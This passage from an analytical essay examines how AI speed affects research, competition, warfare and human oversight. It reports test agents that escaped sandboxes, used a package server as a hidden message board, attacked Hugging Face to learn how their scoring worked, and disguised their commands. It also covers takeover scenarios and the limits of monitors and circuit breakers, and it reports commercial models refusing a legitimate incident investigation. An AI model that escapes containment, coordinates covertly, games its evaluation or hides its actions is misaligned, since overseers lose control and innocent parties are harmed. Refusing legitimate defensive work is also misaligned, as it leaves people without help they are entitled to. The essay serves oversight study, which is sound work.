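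Cunningham and colleagues put the actual gain at about 9 per cent per point. Anthropic's models improved by 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and a fourfold rise in productivity over those 16 points works out to about 9 per cent per point, compounded. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", although the loops seem to be getting stronger.

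The conclusion is probably right for the period as a whole, because the fourfold figure is almost certainly too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which works out to 2 to 4 per cent per point. But a recent change may not show in an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be 19 per cent per point, above the threshold.

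There are signs of such a change. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from about 1 per cent in early 2026 to 26 per cent in August. In a comparison by Anthropic, Mythos Preview's choices of the next step in a research project beat human researchers' choices 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold. Forecasts made in August 2025, before most of this evidence existed, were more cautious. Experts and forecasters with strong track records were asked whether growth in effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more chips, would triple in pace by 2029. The median probability was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the forecasters.

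*AI 2027* supposed that AI would make its fictional company's algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster in early 2026. Anthropic did not find a doubling, which is consistent with that figure but also with a much smaller effect. A better estimate would need to include how much computing power the laboratories use to run AI researchers. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, but outsiders can't tell how large that share is without knowing where it started.

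## Speed in competition and conflict

In a contest, the advantage of speed depends on how much faster one side is than the other and what the faster side can do with the difference. An AI laboratory that doubles its research speed gains nothing on a rival that does the same. A faster side can react first, plan for longer between its opponent's moves, or turn a short lead into a long one.

### Three advantages

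Reacting first is an advantage when several competitors want something that only one can have. The winner gets all of it whether it is ahead by a day or by a millionth of a second.

Planning for longer helps in contests that consist of moves, such as a negotiation or a military campaign. If an opponent takes a week between moves, a mind at 100 times human speed has almost two years to prepare for the next one. Extra planning time has diminishing returns, however, as it did for chess programs. If each move has 30 possible replies and a planner works through them all, looking one move further ahead takes 30 times as much work, so a millionfold speedup adds only about four moves of foresight. Good chess programs search further ahead by ignoring most possibilities, but a planner in a war may not know which ones are safe to ignore.

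Speed can extend a lead. A company that has human-level AI running at 100 times human speed three months before anyone else could do 25 years of thinking before its rivals start. How much progress this brings depends on how much of the work is thinking. The last column of the table uses Amdahl's law to show how long the same work would take at human speed if a tenth of it is waiting that nobody can shorten.

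| Speedup factor (S) | Thinking done in three months | Progress if a tenth of the work is waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 | 25 years | 2.3 years |
| 10,000 | 2,500 years | 2.5 years |
| 1,000,000 | 250,000 years | 2.5 years |

The lead also has a time limit. Once a rival reaches the same speed, it can do the same 25 years of thinking in only three months. The leader is still 25 subjective years ahead, but only three months ahead by the clock. To gain a permanent advantage, the leader has to use those three months to do something the rival can't undo.

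### Decision cycles

A decision cycle is the time an actor needs to observe, decide, act and see the result. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, popularized the idea among military planners as the "OODA loop", which stands for observe, orient, decide and act. Acting inside an opponent's cycle means changing the situation before the opponent's latest decision takes effect, so that the opponent is always responding to circumstances that no longer exist.

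Branwen's *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* describes a robotic hand that plays rock-paper-scissors with the help of a high-speed camera. The robot sees which shape a person's hand is starting to form and makes the winning shape before the throw is over, so it wins every time without any strategy.

Sandberg applies the same reasoning to empires. If a rebellious province can raise an army before the capital's troops arrive, the empire can't hold the province. Empires dealt with this by letting local governors act on their own, which shortened the cycle but gave the governors a chance to rebel too.

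As in research, thinking faster shortens only the time spent thinking. Suppose each side in a conflict needs one hour to observe, eight to think, and three to act and see what happened. If one side thinks at 100 times human speed, its cycle falls from 12 hours to just over four, so it completes almost three cycles for each of its opponent's. Even at a million times human speed, it would complete only three. To go faster, it would need better sensors or faster weapons.

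### The film of the railway platform

Andrew Critch, who works on the risks of AI, uses slow-motion film to give people a sense of large differences in speed. He wrote in 2022 that during his about twelve years of explaining these risks, listeners had often asked for a single story of how AI might go wrong. When he told one, they thought of a way to prevent that scenario and stopped worrying.

He therefore begins with speed. He says transistors can fire about ten million times faster than brain cells, then shows a film of people on a railway platform, shot from an arriving train and slowed down until the people look almost like statues. He asks listeners to imagine a year in which AI systems all over the world decide and act ten million times faster than people. To such systems, people would be like plants or rocks, and might be useful as raw material.

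Critch estimated that he had tried this on about 30 people, half of whom saw the film. All of them seemed more thoughtful after the comparison with plants, and those who saw the film spent much longer thinking of their own ways for things to go wrong. These are Critch's own impressions, and they are evidence of whether the argument persuades people, not of whether it is sound.

The film slows movement far less than the claimed ten million times. One reader calculated from its frame rates that the slowdown is only about 26 times. At a ten-millionfold slowdown, a two-minute film would cover 12 microseconds, in which someone walking would move less than a fiftieth of a millimetre. The ten-million figure also compares the speeds of components, not of thinking. Several readers thought the argument would still work at 100 times human speed.

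The main objection was that faster thinking does not make physical action faster. One critic described a military drone that has to wait for an operator's permission before it fires. An AI that took over the drone could skip that wait, but the drone would not fly any faster. The critic also argued that fast thinking is of limited use without information about the enemy, and that spying takes time.

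Someone replied by imagining a war, or a rivalry between two firms, in which one side gets only four days a year but can discuss its plans in a perfectly secure room. The room would hardly make up for losing the other 361 days. The example corresponds to a speed difference of about 90-fold, and it is a good argument that a slower side would be badly placed even if its secrets were safe. It exaggerates the disadvantage a little, since the slow side's soldiers and factories could keep working all year under standing orders. But its opponent would have the whole year to study those orders and work around them.

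### Races in the stock market

The clearest contests to react first take place on stock exchanges. If the price of American share futures jumps in Chicago, some offers to sell related shares in London become too cheap, so traders' computers race to buy them while the sellers' computers race to withdraw them. Ordinary market records don't show these races because they leave out failed attempts. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses every message that traders and the London Stock Exchange sent each other about the shares of 350 large companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015, including those that came too late.

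The winner of a race most often beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 microseconds, the time light takes to travel 1.5 to 3 kilometres. The average FTSE 100 share had 537 races a day, or about one a minute, and these accounted for 22 per cent of trading volume. The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide. They also calculate that ending the races would reduce the cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17 per cent.

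Six firms accounted for 82 per cent of the wins and 87 per cent of the losses, so much of their effort went into beating one another. In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after the loser's, but the exchange's computers happened to process it first.

Winning these races takes very little thought. The firms build their responses into hardware, and a trader who understood the economy far better would still lose if their order arrived ten microseconds late. Sandberg notes that when the fastest competitor takes nearly everything, it can be rational to buy more speed than would otherwise be efficient to push slower competitors out of the market.

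Exchanges reward tiny advantages in speed because they handle orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Somebody therefore profits even if all the traders see the news at the same instant and have the same equipment. If an exchange instead collected orders for a fraction of a second and settled them together in an auction, a lead of five microseconds would usually be worth nothing.

### AlphaStar and the limits on clicking

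Rules also decided how much speed counted when an AI played professionals at StarCraft II, a computer game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. In January 2019, Google's DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professional players, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, by five games to nil each. DeepMind argued that speed did not explain the result. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either professional, and took about a third of a second to respond.

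Critics said the average was misleading. Professionals often click to no purpose, whereas AlphaStar wasted few actions. During battles, its rate briefly rose above 1,000 actions a minute, with a precision that a person using a mouse could not match. It could also see every visible part of the map at once, so it could direct fights in several places without moving the camera. A newer version that had to move the camera lost a live game to Komincz that month, although it had also had less training.

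DeepMind then tightened the limits. The version it described in *Nature* that October used a camera view and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, equivalent to 264 a minute. AlphaStar still ranked above 99.8 per cent of the human players on the game's official server, without the inhuman bursts of speed that some of its January tactics had depended on.

Branwen points out that researchers limit how fast game-playing programs can click because winning by speed alone is unsatisfying. In a real conflict, nobody could make an opponent accept a speed limit.

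### Attack and repair in cyber security

When a software company announces a flaw in a product, attackers can start exploiting it and users can start repairing it. The security firm Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers first exploited in the third quarter of 2026. The attacks began an average of three days after the announcement (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

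Repairs take much longer. SecurityWeek reports that in Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, which uses figures from 2025, the median time to repair a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. Organisations repaired only 26 per cent of the flaws on a US government list of those known to be under attack. According to IT Brew's *By the numbers*, the median organisation had 16 of these flaws to deal with in 2025, up from 11 in 2024.

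On these figures, attackers are about 14 times faster than defenders. The ratio is rough because the two numbers come from different samples and Rapid7 counted only flaws that attackers chose to exploit. Defenders' thinking speed also explains little of the gap. Often the software company has already written a patch, and its customers are waiting to test it or to find a time when they can shut the system down.

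Attackers have also become faster once they are inside a network. The security firm CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first access and first move to another part of the network. *How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the average fell from 84 minutes in 2022 to 29 in 2025. TechRadar's *'This is an AI arms race'* gives the fastest case as 27 seconds. Microsoft's annual security report, summarised in *Microsoft* (Coker, 2026), says that AI has helped attackers find passwords, spread and steal data in minutes instead of days, though none of the methods are new.

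Criminals achieved the most striking speedup by reorganising their business to remove a wait, which they could have done without AI. Those who break into a network often pass their access to a second group, which carries out the main attack. According to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026*, the median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, making it about 1,300 times faster. Mandiant, the Google-owned company that collected the data, says the first group increasingly works directly with the second instead of selling access on an underground market.

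It is also unclear how much of the general acceleration comes from AI. Rapid7 found that AI was used operationally in only 8 per cent of the threat reports it tracked, and that people still chose the targets. Some intruders gain more from patience than from speed. The median time intruders went undetected rose from 11 days to 14, largely because of spies and North Koreans working in IT jobs.

Defenders can speed up as well. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* reports figures from the security company ReliaQuest. Attackers who broke into its customers' systems took 34 minutes on average to start spreading. Defenders needed 16 hours to contain an intrusion by hand but only four minutes with AI, which would put them half an hour ahead of the average attacker. However, ReliaQuest sells automated security and so has an interest in this comparison,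 and the fastest attackers also needed only four minutes. To respond that quickly, a company has to let software disconnect its computers without human approval.

### Machine-speed war

Armed forces let machines make some decisions for the same reason. A missile that skims the sea at three times the speed of sound may appear over a ship's horizon 30 kilometres away and arrive half a minute later. Many warships therefore carry guns that can detect and shoot down missiles without a person approving each shot.

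The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires that they be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts from this approval systems that defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, if an operator supervises them.

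Some military writers expect the same pressure to spread from missile defence to whole battles. In a 2017 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, Elsa Kania described Chinese strategists who anticipated a "singularity" on the battlefield, a point beyond which people could no longer keep up with machines' decisions. Sandberg describes a milder version that drone pilots already face. As the rest of the system gets faster, the pilot becomes its slowest part, but moral judgement takes time. The pilot gets the blame both for poor performance and for a wrongful strike.

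Each side has a reason to delegate decisions to machines, even if both would prefer not to, because it can act first if only its opponent waits for human approval. If both stop waiting, neither gains an advantage and both lose the chance to reconsider. Some writers fear a "flash war", named after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated forces escalate a clash before anyone can intervene. In a wargame that Yuna Wong and colleagues ran for the research organisation RAND and published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. A single game shows that this can happen but is little evidence of how likely it is.

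Machine speed matters less for a war as a whole than for individual engagements. If an army spends three days planning an attack and four days moving troops and supplies into position, instant planning cuts the cycle from seven days to four. The case for delegating decisions to machines is strongest in jamming, cyber attacks and missile defence, where the weapons are too fast for people to follow.

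Faster machines can also give people more time to decide. Sandberg notes that a nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, but only five between Islamabad and Delhi. If officers needed four of those five minutes to interpret the radar data, a computer that did it in seconds would leave their leaders nearly five minutes to think instead of one. The leaders gain that time only if they make the final decision themselves. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons.

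### From a short lead to domination

Bostrom's 2014 book contains the best-known argument that a lead in AI could settle a contest permanently. He defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. Whether a project gains one depends on how much time separates it from its nearest rival and how long its AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

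In past races for important military technology, the runner-up was usually a few months to a few years behind. If the AI transition takes days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else has started. If it takes decades, several projects are likely to go through it together. As Sandberg explains, a transition of intermediate length might leave governments no time for careful deliberation, but they could still carry out plans made in advance.

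Speed strengthens the argument because it lengthens the lead in subjective time. A project that did 25 years of thinking in three months might find ways to break into its rivals' computers, halt their research or make their weapons useless.

The United States had a lead of this kind from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with the atomic bomb, and it did not use its monopoly to take over the world. Bostrom argues that a machine might behave differently, because it might be more willing to gamble on a very large gain and would not have to hold together a coalition of people with doubts. But the United States was also limited by slow production of bomb material, and two years after the first bomb it had at most a few dozen. A machine with 25 years' worth of new weapon designs would still have to build the weapons.

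In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei asks what a national security adviser should think if 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appeared as a new country in about 2027. Because AI can run hundreds of times faster than people, this country could take ten "cognitive actions" for each of ours. Amodei worries that the country, or a dictator or company controlling it, might dominate the world militarily. He says an official would probably call it the "single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century, possibly ever" (quoted in Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

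Amodei doesn't explain why a speed advantage of hundreds of times shrinks to ten. Amdahl's law would give that result if about a tenth of each action consisted of waiting. Even at ten to one, other countries would have only five weeks of thinking time for every year the new country had. But the scenario doesn't depend much on speed, because fifty million people of such ability would alarm any government even if they thought no faster than the rest of us.

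Amodei also considers the objection that these geniuses would have no bodies. He answers that they could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars, develop better robots, and persuade or pay people to act for them.

### Rivals, facts and helpers

Both arguments are strongest if only one side has fast AI. Among the leading laboratories' current models, the fastest writes only about three times as fast as the slowest in ordinary service. If one side thinks at 100 times human speed and the other at 50, the faster side has only twice its rival's thinking time. In the Komodo chess matches, twice the thinking time gave a clear but far from dominant advantage.

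The gap could widen again if faster AI speeds up its own development, because the leader would then pull further ahead in the months before its rival catches up. This gives laboratories a reason to race. Sandberg cites a theoretical model in which teams tend to skimp on safety work because it slows them down. In the model, knowing how close their rivals are increases the danger. People outside the race would have little say in the outcome, since even the slower of the two AIs would be far too fast for them to keep up with.

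A speed advantage also helps less when information is scarce. A state that wanted to disarm a nuclear rival would need to locate all of the rival's missile submarines. If it had found nine out of ten, centuries of thought about the same data might not reveal the last one, which could destroy the state's cities.

Acting before the facts are clear is also risky. According to Sandberg, oil prices jumped in 2013 after Israel's military posted a message recalling the 1973 Yom Kippur War. Trading programs apparently mistook the message for news. Checking would have taken too long, and once the price was moving, traders who acted only on the truth could lose money. A fast mind that can list what it might learn does better to prepare a response to each possibility while it waits, then act as soon as the news arrives.

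Plans that need people's help are harder to speed up, because the slowest participant sets the pace of any exchange. A mind at 1,000 times human speed could hold about a thousand conversations at once by attending to each person in turn, and each would feel they had its full attention. Some people who discussed Critch's film thought this might be enough to organise a revolution. But anyone it approaches might report it. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent after a hundred approaches and more than 99.99 per cent after a thousand.

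The AI would avoid that risk, and the delay, if it needed fewer people. The same is true of companies and armies that use AI. Those that wait for human approval will be slower than those that don't, so competition gives all of them a reason to stop waiting.

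## Human oversight of faster systems

People who keep the right to stop a machine can still lose control of it if they learn too late what it is doing. Sandberg calls the difference in speed between a process and its controller a "cybernetic gap". In one of his examples, a helmsman who reacts too slowly turns the boat too far, notices late, and then turns too far the other way.

### Steering with old information

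The simplest equation for a controller with a delay is

x'(t) = −k × x(t − τ)

Here x is the error, x' is its rate of change, k is the strength of the correction, and τ is now the controller's delay. The controller responds to the error as it was τ ago. The error dies away only if kτ is less than π/2, or about 1.57.

At that limit, the error swings steadily back and forth. The swing x = cos(ωt) satisfies the equation when ω = k and ωτ = π/2, so each full swing lasts four delays and the controller's information is a quarter of a swing old. When the error passes through zero, the controller is still responding to its peak, so it applies the strongest correction when none is needed.

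Suppose a manager supervises a software agent that spends an advertising budget. Her figures are three hours old (the delay, τ) and she corrects errors at a rate of 10 per cent an hour (k), so kτ is 0.3. If the agent speeds up tenfold, it also responds to her instructions ten times as fast, which raises k tenfold. Her delay stays at three hours, so kτ rises to 3.

| Speed of the agent | kτ | What happens to an error |
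|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | It shrinks smoothly to nothing |
| 4 times faster | 1.2 | It overshoots, but each swing is about two-thirds the size of the last |
| 5.2 times faster | 1.57 | It swings back and forth indefinitely |
| 10 times faster | 3 | Each swing is about 2.2 times the size of the last |

The manager could make the system stable again by correcting a tenth as strongly. Errors would then last as long as they did before, but the agent would spend ten times as much money during each one.

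Errors that grow by themselves are harder to control. If an error doubles every T minutes, a controller of this kind can contain it only when the delay is shorter than about 1.44 × T, however strongly it corrects. A person responding in this way with a fifteen-minute delay could not contain a fault that doubled every ten minutes. Sandberg mentions "Warhol worms", hypothetical programs that could spread across the internet in about fifteen minutes.

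The equation describes someone who makes gradual adjustments. Supervisors of AI systems more often choose between letting a system run and stopping it, so they need to notice a problem, decide and act before the harm happens.

### More text than anyone can read

An agent that writes 100 tokens a second is 20 times faster than a careful reader, who reads about five (roughly 225 words a minute). If it ran for 24 hours, one person would need 60 eight-hour days to read what it wrote.

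Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had roughly 30,000 agents running at once. If they all wrote continuously at 100 tokens a second, they would produce three million tokens a second. At a reading speed of five tokens a second, 600,000 people would have to be reading at any moment to keep up, which would take about 2.5 million employees working 40-hour weeks. Agents spend much of their time waiting for tools, but even if they wrote for only a tenth of the time, keeping up would take 60,000 readers at once.

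One alternative is to read a random sample. A hundred people could read one token in 6,000 of the full output. They would have about a 63 per cent chance of seeing a fault that occurred 6,000 times, but only a one-in-6,000 chance of seeing one that occurred once. Sampling is therefore a good way to find bad habits, but it would probably miss a single disastrous act.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, according to the joint report that the two US market regulators published that September.

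| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | An investment company's program starts selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | The price of the futures falls by about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-speed traders' computers trade more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but buy only about 200 more than they sell |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the exchange pauses futures trading for five seconds |
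| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the futures begin to recover |
| By 3:00 | Most share prices have returned to sensible levels, after more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60 per cent away from those at 2:40 |

The selling program was set to make up 9 per cent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. When the high-speed traders passed contracts back and forth, volume rose and the program sold faster, creating a feedback loop that no human trader had time to understand. The automatic pause ended the fall in futures, but regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation. People still disagree about the causes, and in 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader who had placed large orders that he meant to cancel.

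Neil Johnson and colleagues searched share prices from 2006 to early 2011 for crashes and spikes that lasted less than 1.5 seconds, and found 18,520, or roughly 14 per trading day. They counted an event only if the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8 per cent. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), they argued that markets behave differently on timescales shorter than about a second, which are too fast for people to take part. They noted that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that a king is in danger.

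They attribute these events to many programs sharing a few strategies and so doing the same thing at once. Others have blamed market rules, especially those for a type of order that can be filled at successive prices on one exchange without a check for better prices elsewhere. Either way, a human supervisor could only have studied these events afterwards.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measured how well models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet and away from other agents. But the agents could fetch software packages from a shared server called Artifactory.

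Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They used Artifactory to exchange messages and reach the internet, then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how the test's automatic scoring worked. The times below come from OpenAI's technical report, except for the time the attack ended, which comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

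| Date in 2026 (UTC) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages on Artifactory during training and reached the internet through it | An OpenAI team noticed messages and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Staff found the break-in and rebuilt the server |
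| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Ran their first command on a Hugging Face server | |
| Early 12 July | Gained administrative access to several groups of servers | |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Took their last recorded action | Hugging Face had cut off network access |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was safe |
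| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's systems | An alert arrived at 12:03, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI realised that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face |

The agents gained administrative access across several groups of servers less than 13 hours after their first command. OpenAI didn't suspect its own agents until more than eight days after that command. It made the connection when it contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack.

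Speed explains only part of this delay. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The busiest day had 7,677, or one every 11 seconds on average, which is slow enough for a person to follow. The difficulty was knowing which log entries to follow. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools raised warnings, but nobody connected them in time. OpenAI's staff had traced the June alert to agents using Artifactory as a message board, but the leaders of incident response did not grasp its significance.

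The slow response also gave later models time to learn the same behavior. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of training for a "highly persistent" experimental model to 11 June, about two weeks after the OpenAI team noticed the messages. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the attack trained while the message board and internet access were available.

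About 1,200 agents used the July message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. Anyone who watched one agent would have seen only a fragment of the attack. Sandberg warns of systems whose parts work well separately but misbehave together. This case was less subtle because many of the individual agents were also breaking the rules.

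The investigators also had too much to read. The agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, which would take one person nearly five working weeks to read at ten seconds each. There were also about 1,300 much longer transcripts of the agents' work. METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI, used about $400,000 of free computing credits, and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which the team described as often unreliable. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's own response, so the only account of what its staff noticed, and when, comes from the company.

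### Takeoffs and decisions made in advance

The same comparison of speeds underlies Bostrom's three kinds of "takeoff", his word for the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence:

- A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. People have time to argue, train experts, pass laws and correct their mistakes.
- A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. People can respond, but they mostly have to rely on institutions and plans that already exist.
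- A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. It may be over before most people notice, so the outcome depends on earlier preparations.

These categories depend on how quickly people can act as well as on how quickly AI improves. If governments could write and enforce good laws in an afternoon, a takeoff of several months would leave them plenty of time. Since they can't, they would rely on plans made in advance, which Sandberg calls "cached" actions.

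The Hugging Face attack, though not a takeoff, shows why it matters to decide on responses in advance when an incident unfolds over hours. Between the alert on 19 July and the first steps to stop the test, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of the machine that hosted Artifactory. A standing order to stop the test first and investigate afterwards could have prevented much of that. OpenAI now plans to define which kinds of behaviour require which response, and who has the authority to pause or end a run.

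A plan covers only the situations its writers anticipated. The staff who handled the June alert had the right explanation but let the test continue. A prepared rule would have helped them only if it had treated messages between agents as an emergency, and few people would have written such a rule before that summer.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a machine that carries out a decision people made in advance. The five-second pause in the Flash Crash is the best example of its value, since it acted faster than any person could. But the US stock market also had a market-wide breaker, which did not trigger that day because it required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index and the index fell by about 9 per cent.

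Sandberg explains that a circuit breaker needs to measure something that is present when, and only when, there is a reason to stop. Prices and trading volumes are easy to measure, but they can miss subtler warnings, such as a change in how different shares move together. He also worries that a circuit breaker gives people a false sense of security, because it stops only the events its designers described.

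People who know what triggers a halt may also rush to act before it happens. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that closed its stock markets for the rest of the day if they fell 7 per cent. It closed them twice in the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended it, because the prospect of a halt seemed to be making investors sell sooner.

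With AI agents, false alarms would be a serious problem. If 30,000 agents each took 1,000 actions a day, a breaker that wrongly stopped one action in 100,000 would cause 300 needless stoppages a day, and operators would be tempted to make it less sensitive. OpenAI's June alert had the opposite weakness, because it warned people but did not stop anything by itself.

### Deliberate delays

Some stock exchanges deliberately slow down every order. The American exchange IEX sends orders through 61 kilometres of coiled fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. The delay makes it harder for the fastest traders to exploit prices that are about to change, which reduces the value of winning the races described earlier. But it is too short for people to intervene, since a human reaction takes about 700 times as long.

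A delay has to last minutes or hours to give a person time to step in. Waiting one minute at each step of a 1,000-step task adds almost 17 hours to an agent's work, and the wait helps only if somebody uses it to check that work. Companies that compete on speed have a reason to remove such delays, but Sandberg points out that governments can require them, so that everyone under the same law waits equally long.

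### Approval for irreversible acts

Supervisors could save most of this time by requiring approval only for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the last copy of a file, sending money abroad or publishing a secret. Sandberg's general reason for making such decisions slowly is that people usually know more later, and an irreversible choice leaves them no chance to use what they learn.

Suppose that one in 1,000 of the 30 million daily actions is irreversible, and each approval takes a minute. The company would need about 63 people working eight-hour days, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands it would need to read everything. But somebody has to sort the actions, and many harmful ones look harmless. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents sent messages by creating folders with long names. One agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on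 the message board. A rule about irreversible acts might have flagged the sharing, but probably not the creation of the folders that made it possible.

Human approval is also an effective check only if the reviewer examines each request. A person who has approved 400 harmless requests in one morning may not look closely at the next one. If the agent explains its own requests, the reviewer depends on those explanations being honest and complete.

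### Supervisors that run at machine speed

An AI supervisor can read as fast as another AI writes. If it passed on one token in 10,000 from Anthropic's agents, 60 people could read the resulting 300 tokens a second. They would depend on the supervisor's choices, because they would never see anything it failed to pass on.

Hugging Face's defence is the best evidence that this can work. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a system using language models to sort security warnings first detected the attack. The company later used AI agents to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would normally take days. It first tried commercial models for this, but they refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The company had to switch to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers.

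OpenAI argues that the automatic safeguards in its commercial products would have classified the attack as unsafe. It had switched some safeguards off for the test to measure what the models could do without them. The claim is plausible, but it is the company's own judgement after the event.

Fast supervisors may also overlook the same problems as the systems they watch if both come from similar training. They also depend on accurate records, but METR found that agents had disguised the commands they were running in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, although always on a small scale.

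Sandberg also raises a political objection. Software can speed up the routine parts of government, such as checking forms against clear rules. But if officials come to prefer questions that software can decide quickly, they may neglect those that need judgement, and people may have to obey decisions that no one can explain to them.

### Slowing development

The remaining option is to slow the development of faster and more capable systems. Calls to do this became prominent in 2026, including the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* and Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

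The laboratories have also paused some of their own work. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, five days after linking the model to it. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its other training, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses show that companies can stop when they have a specific problem to fix, but they are weaker evidence that companies would accept a long slowdown while rivals carried on.

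A pause helps people supervise fast machines only if they use the time to improve supervision. If a laboratory waits three months and then releases the same system to the same supervisors, the cybernetic gap is as wide as it would have been without the wait. Sandberg recommends a version of this that Bostrom calls differential technology development, which means developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against.

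Whether waiting reduces the total risk depends on where the risk comes from. Bostrom distinguishes a "transition risk", which comes from making a change, from a "state risk", which lasts as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. More preparation can make the arrival of superintelligence safer, but a longer wait also means more years in which a nuclear war could happen. Some people hope that superintelligence would remove such dangers, which is their strongest reason to hurry, but this reason is persuasive only if they expect to control the system when it arrives.

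Sandberg adds that extra time helps most with problems that people solve by experience, and less with problems that need foresight. Supervising today's agents is largely something people learn by experience. OpenAI, for example, has changed its procedures because of an attack that it could study afterwards. A fast takeoff might not allow a second attempt, so a slowdown would be most useful before the takeoff began, while mistakes were still small enough to learn from.
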